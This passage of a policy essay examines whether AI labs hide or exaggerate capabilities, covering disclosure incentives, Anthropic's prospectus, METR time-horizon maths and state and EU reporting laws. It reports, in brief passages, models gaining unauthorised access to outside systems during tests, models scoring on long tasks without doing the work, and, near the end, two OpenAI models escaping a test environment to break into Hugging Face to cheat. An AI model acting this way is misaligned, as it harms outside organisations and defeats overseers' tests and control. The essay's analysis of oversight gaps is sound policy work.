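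Fear of regulators can also lead firms to hide their strongest results, as in Wagenhofer's model. Reporting a dangerous ability invites restrictions at once, but a lab that hides it risks them only if somebody finds out. For example, when labs told the American government about weaknesses in encryption, the National Security Agency reportedly wanted them to pause that research.

AI labs are more like Wagenhofer's firms than like the drug companies in Turner's audits, whose regulator already had a list of their trials. Releasing a model can also bring duties that using it internally does not. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York require a lab to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model when it makes the model available to others, though both states also require confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. A lab that wants to avoid public scrutiny therefore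 has a reason not to release a model.

### Whether a tighter race would silence labs

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that competition could soon push labs towards secrecy instead of release. Labs now compete by releasing models often. But a company that believes the first to build artificial general intelligence will gain an insurmountable advantage should care more about getting there first than about this year's sales. It might keep its models to itself and use them for research, expanding from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions.

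On this view, the lab would stop selling models that help its rivals catch up and release nothing comparable until it had a model that clearly beat theirs. It would also stop telling rivals about its progress, because news of an advance might make them work faster. Stix and colleagues call this "cooling" the race. They infer that Safe Superintelligence, a company founded with a superintelligent system as its only planned product, would probably keep all its earlier models internal.

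Stix and colleagues also cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic could have held the model back without believing it was about to win a race, so the case shows that a lab can withhold an important product but doesn't show why. Stix and colleagues acknowledge they found little public evidence about internal use.

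The argument is plausible, but it holds only if the lab believes its lead is large enough to matter, its investors are willing to wait, and research is worth more to it than sales. Silence must also slow rivals down, whereas in Gill's model of a patent race, the leader discourages its competitor by disclosing its progress.

Labs' behaviour since 2025 fits one half of the prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of their strongest models off the market, but they have announced major results from those models within days or weeks. If a lab stopped sharing information, outsiders might not notice immediately. Two of the people Field and colleagues interviewed named the decision to keep models internal for a research advantage as a milestone to watch for, but outsiders could detect that decision only if the lab had previously released or announced enough for its silence to stand out.

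### What a stock-market listing changes

In 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public for the first time, which exposed it to rules about what companies must tell investors. On 1 June it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator (Anthropic, 2026). It made a version public on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026), nearly five months after the SEC could first read the draft.

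An American prospectus must contain financial accounts, describe the main risks to the business, and discuss known trends likely to affect revenue. The company must also file contracts on which its business substantially depends, though it may black out terms that are both immaterial and confidential. It may not make false statements or mislead investors with half-truths, but it has no general duty to reveal everything an investor would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate the main federal rule against securities fraud merely by staying silent.

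None of these rules requires labs to list their unreleased models or disclose their test scores. A lab whose internal model was about to transform its business would probably have to mention the trend, but could do so in general terms. The law also puts more pressure on companies to disclose bad news than good news. Investors sue when they lose money, and those who bought shares before a company revealed a secret advance would probably have made money.

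An unlisted lab can persuade investors by demonstrating its technology privately, but a listed lab that wants the market to value an advance has to announce it. A listed American company that tells selected investors something important must also tell the public, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. Investors who agree cannot lawfully trade on what they learned, so a private demonstration does little for the share price.

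Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted over 90 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, with 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models were becoming harder to monitor. It also reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. But it had already published accounts of those incidents, and Mowshowitz thought much of the document repeated what the company had said many times.

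Mowshowitz found the business plan more revealing. He reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to build and improve AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its agents can already run code and pass hours of work to other agents, but they cannot yet build and train new models alone. Investors therefore know the goal but have few figures to judge how close Anthropic is to it.

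Some of the missing figures would be useful to people watching for danger. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the filing does not say how many tokens (the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure use) Anthropic's models process for customers. It also omits how much contracted computing power suppliers have delivered or Anthropic is using. With both numbers, outsiders could estimate how much computing the company keeps for its own research. Oil and gas producers already have to report their output, average prices and average production costs using common definitions, and Strauss and O'Reilly want similar rules for AI companies.

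Anthropic had also not filed its contracts with its main computing suppliers by early November, but investors found some of the terms in other companies' documents. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investor newsletter, reports that SpaceX's prospectus disclosed an agreement to sell Anthropic computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month. A company that lists its shares can therefore expose another company's secrets. Here, outsiders learned about the computing power Anthropic was buying, but not what its models could do with it.

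Annual reports from British listed companies suggest that risk warnings are often vague. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used an AI model to classify 9,821 of these reports. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% gave substantive details, such as how the harm might happen and what the company was doing about it. Only seven of the 9,821 reports described harm that AI had already caused. Most of these companies buy AI rather than develop it, so the result shows only that a duty to describe risks can produce a lot of text with little information.

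Investors and the public also need different information. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing has little about risks to everyone else. A model that damaged other companies without hurting Anthropic's profits might matter a great deal to the public but hardly at all to shareholders.

Shareholders may also push Anthropic to release models sooner. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts could criticise it as too slow if OpenAI released a stronger model first. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to check whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target.

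Ordinary shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to reveal advances. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders have 50.1% of votes on most matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the directors. But Anthropic will want a high share price if it needs to raise more money. On balance, listing probably encourages a lab to announce its achievements sooner, without requiring it to reveal how it uses its best models.

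### The marketing objection

The evidence on incentives could also mean that labs exaggerate their advances. A lab that says its model is too dangerous to release gets publicity for an exceptional product, appears responsible, and keeps most outsiders from testing its claims. Investors may also value the company more highly. If labs often exaggerate, their unreleased models are less advanced than they seem.

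This suspicion has some history. OpenAI initially withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019, saying people might use it to produce convincing fake text. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked there at the time. Fortune (2026) mentioned the episode in April, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to about 40 organisations while rumours of a share sale were circulating. In early June, three days after submitting its draft prospectus, Anthropic published the account of its AI-written code, warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and called for an industry-wide pause.

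The State of Brand, in a commentary on Anthropic's pledge, pointed out that the company would pause only if its rivals verifiably did too, and that the systems needed to verify this do not exist yet. It called the promise "excellent copy for a prospectus", though it accepted that self-improving AI might be real. Some of the more sceptical people Field and colleagues interviewed said that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they have to satisfy investors, whereas academics have to satisfy reviewers.

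A shortage of chips strengthens the objection, because it can make a model too expensive to offer to millions of customers. A lab would rather say it withheld such a model out of caution than because of cost, and outsiders would see the same decision either way.

The objection that these claims are hype is much weaker where outsiders can check the work. Mathematicians verified OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs, so those results were not hype. Mythos is an intermediate case, because only partner organisations could test it. The incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems would also make poor advertising, since they could bring lawsuits and regulation.

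The objection applies most strongly to claims about research speed. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, because some of the code may be unnecessary or of little value. Only Anthropic can measure how much progress the extra code represents.

Mills considered the prospectus "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was downplaying the danger to sound like a normal business. If talk of catastrophe were mainly meant to impress investors, a prospectus would be a natural place to emphasise it, so Mowshowitz's reading is some evidence against the objection. The length of the warnings is not evidence either way, because lawyers list risks partly to protect the company from lawsuits.

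### How a lab can boast and keep secrets

A lab can boast while keeping secrets because different audiences want different information. Investors, customers and recruits want to know what a model can do. Rivals gain most from knowing how the lab built it. Regulators and the public need to know how the lab is using it and what has gone wrong. A lab therefore gains by publishing an impressive proof, withholding the training method, and saying little about its internal use. General Electric did much the same with its synthetic diamonds in 1955.

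Labs can boast about their internal use of AI while withholding the figures that would let others check the claim. Anthropic has impressed people by publishing the share of its code that Claude writes. It has not published how much of its computing power goes to research, which would help people estimate how far it has automated its work.

Exaggeration and concealment should leave different evidence behind:

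| Evidence | If labs mainly exaggerate | If labs mainly conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Dated internal test results | Announcements go beyond what the tests showed | Tests showed abilities long before any announcement |
| Public use of a model the lab once withheld | Users cannot reproduce the claimed results | Users find important abilities the lab had known about but never mentioned |
| Use inside the company | Staff make little use of the withheld model | Staff rely on it for important work |
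| Timing of announcements | Claims become stronger before the lab raises money | News comes out after a leak or a rival's announcement |
| Former employees' accounts | Publicity went further than the results justified | The lab never announced some of its most important results |

The timing evidence is hard to interpret. Anthropic's June warning came close to its draft prospectus, but labs raise money so often that many announcements would fall near a funding round by chance. Heavy internal use of Model 2 suggests that an unreleased model can be valuable to its owner, though the evidence of that use also comes from Anthropic.

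Dated test results would be the best evidence of whether a lab exaggerates or conceals its capabilities, provided that they included failures and the lab could not choose which results to show. They might show that the same lab exaggerates how reliable its products are when selling them and conceals how much of its research its best model already does.

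## What concealment does to warnings based on public milestones

When a lab delays disclosing an advance, outsiders judge the lab by an older, lower level of ability. How much they underestimate it depends on how long the delay lasts and how fast the ability is growing.

### The cost of delay

Suppose a measured ability doubles every d months and outsiders learn of each advance L months late. They have then missed L/d doublings, so

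true level = 2^(L/d) × visible level.

If an ability doubles every four months and public results lag six months behind, the true level is about 2.8 times (2^1.5) what outsiders can see.

A warning also has to come early enough for people to act on it. Passing a law or replacing a bank's encryption takes time, and the ability keeps growing in the meantime. If the response takes R months, the alarm must go off when the visible level reaches the dangerous level divided by 2^((L+R)/d). With the same numbers and a twelve-month response, the divisor is 2^4.5, so the alarm must go off at about 1/23 of the dangerous level.

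The best-known measure to put into this formula is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later revision. By October 2026, METR's estimated doubling time for recent models was about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at 3.6 months.

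| Doubling time | True level compared with visible level, after a six-month lag | How far below the danger to set the alarm, with a twelve-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's first estimate) | 1.8 times | 6 times |
| 129 days (METR's fit in October 2026) | 2.7 times | 19 times |
| 3.6 months (METR's update in November 2026) | 3.2 times | 32 times |

The last column is sensitive to small errors. The 95% confidence interval around the 129-day figure runs from 104 to 158 days, which would put the alarm anywhere from 38 times below the danger (at 104 days) to 11 times below it (at 158 days).

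Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete a task that would take an expert a month, or about 160 working hours. With a factor of 32, the warning would have to come at five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours as the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Officials would have had to start preparing then, and few could have justified that to voters when the model still failed half the time at five-hour programming tasks.

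Most of this margin comes from the slow response. Even with no lag, the alarm would have to go off 10 times below the danger, and the six-month lag multiplies that by about three. Cutting the government's response time from twelve months to six would shrink the margin as much as ending the lag would. The short delays before labs announced their mathematical proofs hardly matter by this measure, since a two-week lag hides growth of only about 9%.

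The formula assumes steady growth, but if AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time could shorten while officials are still responding. If it fell to 1.8 months, the same 18 months would contain ten doublings, and the alarm would have to go off at about a thousandth of the dangerous level.

### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a computer can usually score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. Its November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs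 useful. Abilities that depend on this kind of judgement might be growing more slowly than the time horizon.

METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Even for a public model, the tests usually take a week or two. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its list 25 days after the model's release.

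Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used before the November update. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, meaning the model had found a way to score without doing the work.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a warning triggered at a particular number of hours could therefore come about four months early or late, even if labs hid nothing.

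A model with twice the time horizon is not twice as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. The formula is therefore safest to use for counting months. Its multiples apply to the score, and someone still has to judge at what score a model becomes dangerous.

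### What outsiders can infer from silence

Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a lab has crossed some threshold, and the lab says nothing. What they should conclude depends on how often labs announce such things. If a is the chance that a lab would have announced the crossing by now, and labs that have not crossed never claim to have done so, Bayes' rule gives

chance of a crossing, given silence = 0.3(1 − a) / [0.3(1 − a) + 0.7].

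If labs announce 90% of the milestones they reach, silence lowers the chance that a lab has reached a given milestone from 30% to about 4%. If they announce 40%, silence lowers it only to about 20%, and if they announce 10%, only to about 28%.

Silence from a whole industry is less reassuring than silence from one lab. Suppose three labs each have an independent 30% chance of having crossed the threshold, and labs that cross it announce it 40% of the time. If all three are silent, the chance that at least one has crossed is still about 50%. If the announcement rate were 90%, the chance would be about 12%.

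The value of a depends on how long outsiders have waited. A lab certain to announce an advance within six months might have only a small chance of announcing it in the first week. The value of a also depends on whether the lab has noticed the ability.

We cannot estimate the chance that a lab discloses an advance from past disclosures alone, because they leave out the advances labs kept secret. Given labs' incentives, this chance is probably high for a famous proof and much lower for a system that speeds up the lab's own research. People who see labs announce proof after proof may therefore be too quick to take silence about such systems as evidence that labs don't have them.

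Silence can also raise suspicion, as it did for Flyorov when fission papers disappeared from the journals. Suppose a lab regularly publishes a figure, and we put the chance that it has crossed the threshold at 30%. Then it stops publishing. If it would stop 60% of the time after crossing and 5% of the time otherwise, the chance that it has crossed rises to about 84%.

Exaggeration makes an announcement weaker evidence that a lab has crossed the threshold. If labs that have crossed it announce it 40% of the time, and labs that have not crossed it claim to have done so 20% of the time, an announcement raises the chance that a lab has crossed it only to 46%.

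### Late warnings that have nothing to do with secrecy

Warnings can also come late when labs hide nothing, so it helps to ask whether a warning would still have been late if every lab had disclosed its advances immediately.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and found 18,574. For 12,668 of them, they could compare the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They compared capabilities using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

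The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best public one, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. None of the papers' gap is due to secrecy, since anyone could use the better models. Researchers may have chosen weaker models because of cost or access, but the audit could not establish why.

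Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. A reader of such an abstract could conclude that AI fails at diagnosing patients, even though the researchers had tested only a small, outdated model. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts stated whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

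The 10.45 figure is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when testing took place, so the audit had to estimate most dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The audit also did not rerun any tests, so it cannot show how many conclusions a newer model would have overturned.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, even when the trends were public. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and the general public made some of the largest errors. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious. Even Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

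Concealment can explain only a small part of such errors. Labs have rarely kept known advances from the public for more than a few months, so a forecaster who knew everything the labs knew would still have had to predict most of the 18 months. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Their inside knowledge may have helped, but people who always expect fast progress also look well informed when progress is fast.

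Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar experience. On 14 January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Anthropic presumably had some version of the model in January, so an insider might have done slightly better. But her main mistake was to expect the older trend to continue with only a small adjustment.

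Rules that use computing power to identify dangerous models can also miss some of them. California's law on frontier models applies to those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms.

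Figures from Epoch AI support the general point. It estimates that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released six months earlier, is about 86 times as high. Yet the two models have almost the same score on the index (148 and 147). Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, but even if that estimate were several times too high, the difference in training computation would still be large.

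Secrecy worsens this problem but doesn't cause it. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had typically been too high, and Epoch AI gives no figure for most leading closed models. If labs published their exact totals, outsiders would see sooner that a threshold had stopped working, but capable models would still fall below it.

### How far forecasters rely on the labs' own figures

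The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, updated its forecasts several times in 2026, and its sources changed over the year. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still relied mainly on METR's public time horizons. The update predicted when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

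By the summer, the project gave most weight to how much AI was speeding up programmers inside the labs. It relied partly on Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, whose estimates of the speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Such surveys are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it objected to the size and framing of a staff survey and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

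On 5 November METR published the results of eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, during which METR staff saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

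Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They all now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. Previously, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. They calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

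A group that studies AI progress full time had thought the situation METR described very unlikely, and learned of it only because Anthropic gave METR access. Other inputs to the same forecast also came from inside the labs. Extending Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research and development AI had automated gave a date in late 2027, while extending staff members' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028.

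Sceptics, too, rely on numbers that the labs chose to publish. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about the tasks AI completes inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, an alarm based on METR's measure would go off far too early for real research work.

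Outsiders also lack the data to settle disagreements about how to interpret the numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments, not only from AI's contribution. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how much computing power Anthropic devotes to experiments. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

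### Which milestones a lab can most easily hide

The table ranks four kinds of milestone by how easily a lab can have the underlying capability without the milestone appearing, starting with the hardest to hide.

| Milestone | Why labs usually show it | How it can fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a well-known public problem | Fame, and the risk that a rival will solve it first | The lab says nothing, or never tries the problem |
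| A benchmark score | Advertising to customers and investors | The lab leaves out its best model or an alarming test |
| A product release | Revenue | The lab keeps the model in-house or sells a weaker one |
| Faster AI research inside the lab | Some value in impressing investors | Nothing happens outside the lab |

Labs have the most reason to announce solved problems, because several labs are working on the same famous problems and one that waits may lose the credit. Publishing a proof also gives away little. Benchmark scores are nearly as attractive to announce, but a lab can choose which ones to publish.

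A lab can't hide a product release, but it can delay one for months, as OpenAI did with the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, so the lack of a release is poor evidence that the lab has nothing better. Research speed comes last because measuring it requires comparing it with how fast the lab would have gone without AI, which even the lab can only estimate.

The order is unfortunate for anyone who wants a warning. A proof about fluid flow harms nobody, and it is hard to know which theorem would show that a model is close to becoming dangerous. But faster AI research could leave less time to prepare for every other advance.

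### The case for relying on public milestones

There is a good argument that concealment will stay limited. Labs need customers, their executives boast, and their staff talk. If one lab hides an advance, a close rival will probably announce something similar.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, provide a further but delayed check. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or about 8 points on its index. Once an open-weight model has an ability, no company can hide it. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a four-month gap puts closed models at about 2.2 times the level the public can freely examine.

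Unreleased models may also be only slightly ahead of public ones. METR's graph of Anthropic's progress includes a few unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, calculates that two of them were only 1.6 or 1.7 points above public models with the same dates. At the recent rate of progress, that is about three weeks. This is a rough reading of one graph from one company, but it fits the short lags for most advances since 2025.

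However, the four-month gap is less dependable than it looks. It measures the time between public releases, so it leaves out any time the closed model spent in-house before its release. Open-weight developers can also learn from closed models by distillation, so if the leading labs stopped releasing their best models, open-weight models would probably fall further behind just when outsiders needed them most. Models with similar benchmark scores also may not be equally useful for research.

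### Automated AI research as the hardest test

This argument is strong for proofs and chatbots but much weaker for the automation of AI research. A lab and its close rivals have the same competitive reason to keep a research tool to themselves, and outsiders cannot learn from a leak whether progress has become 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Outsiders can test some research skills on an open-weight model, but they cannot test how much those skills would achieve with a lab's computing power and private data.

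Companies have revealed some information by boasting, and Anthropic's case shows how good that information is. Its policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation could plausibly be the cause. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

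Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence may have been true, but someone relying on it would have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic's staff did.

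The public then had to wait for a better account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later, or about one doubling at the latest rate. In the same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public one that the company had already crossed that threshold.

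Part of this delay would have occurred even if firms had disclosed everything. METR's interval for the speed-up includes values above and below two, and a change in the rate of progress only becomes clear after several more models. People will therefore disagree about whether a threshold of exactly two has been crossed. A threshold of, say, 1.5 would leave room for this uncertainty but cause more false alarms.

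The news also lost detail as it spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

Outsiders can look for signs of faster research in the models that labs release. If benchmark scores start to rise more steeply, AI may be speeding up the research. But this evidence arrives late and is hard to interpret. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and it could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The method also works only while labs keep releasing their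 best models. A lab that automated its research and kept the resulting models in-house could be progressing faster than ever while its public scores seemed to level off.

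## Whether reporting rules and outside inspectors can replace public milestones

Outsiders can sometimes learn about an advance without an announcement from the lab. Some governments require labs to file reports, some labs have let inspectors in, and employees sometimes disclose what they know. These sources can cover models that the public cannot use, but officials and inspectors usually see much more of the information than the public does.

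### What labs must report

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical rules on internal models. The European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act and a code of practice that companies can sign.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 |
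| Regular reports on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary of risk assessments every quarter | General account of safety procedures, with a detailed report only for models on the market |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
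| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new state office for AI | The EU's AI Office |

New York opened registration for large AI developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which also mentions an Illinois law that starts in 2027. At the federal level, companies are adopting a self-regulatory framework that President Trump set out, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

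The public sees few of these reports. People cannot get California's incident reports through a records request (CalMatters, 2025), though officials can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out. New York also exempts its incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, California's emergency office must send lawmakers a yearly account of incidents, but it will include only anonymized, combined information.

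An earlier version of SB 53 would have required labs to publish their risk assessments of internal models and, from 2030, to be checked by independent auditors. Lawmakers removed both requirements to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is about Anthropic's average revenue every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

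### Advances that the laws miss

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by evading control. Faster AI research is not on this list, so a lab whose models had tripled its rate of progress would have to mention this only if the lab had linked the speedup to one of those dangers in its own assessment.

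The European code is better in this respect. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk (Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*).

The American laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves out most of the Claude models released in 2026. California encourages labs to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to.

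Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send California summaries about internal use. Late changes raised this threshold from $100 million, partly to protect small firms from the burden. But the threshold also exempts a company that earns little because it keeps everything internal. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has a superintelligent system, could in principle train a very capable model and have to send California only incident reports.

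For a lab that the law covers, the delay is moderate, averaging six weeks if summaries are quarterly and new abilities appear at random times. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by about 78% in a full quarter. On that schedule, officials would still have heard of GPT-4 much sooner than the public did. However, the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the clause that lets a developer specify "another reasonable schedule".

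Kwon and Casper identify another problem with timing. Customers want a stable product, so a lab releases distinct versions that a regulator can assess one at a time. An internal model can change every day as staff train it on company code, give it new tools or connect it to other models. Each change may look too small to report, and the lab decides what counts as substantial. Both states require a lab to review its safeguards before "extensive" internal use, but neither defines the term, so a model can go from experiment to essential tool without a clear date when the duty began.

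### Whether European law covers internal models

The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, including for its "own use", but the relevant article on general-purpose models mentions only placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper address this gap by citing one of the Act's explanatory passages, which treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Labs usually have to connect a model to tools and computers to use it for work, so Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most internal models in regular use.

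Pistillo is less sure and calls it "an open question". One possible objection is that the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper read this exemption narrowly and think speeding up the development of a commercial model should not qualify, though a lab would presumably argue that it should.

Even if Kwon and Casper are right, they expect officials to receive little information. A lab must submit the detailed report, with test results and descriptions of capabilities, only when it places a model on the market. For a model kept inside the lab, regulators mainly get a general description of the lab's procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their other argument, since a model that counts as on the market for one purpose might also count as on the market for the detailed report. A lab's lawyers could exploit that uncertainty for a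 long time.

### The break-in that California's law missed

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on the test. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls. The deception must happen outside a test meant to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm, so the law can leave out near misses, which are the incidents most useful as warnings.

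OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and to the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the break-in reportable under the AI Act but thinks future incidents may not be.

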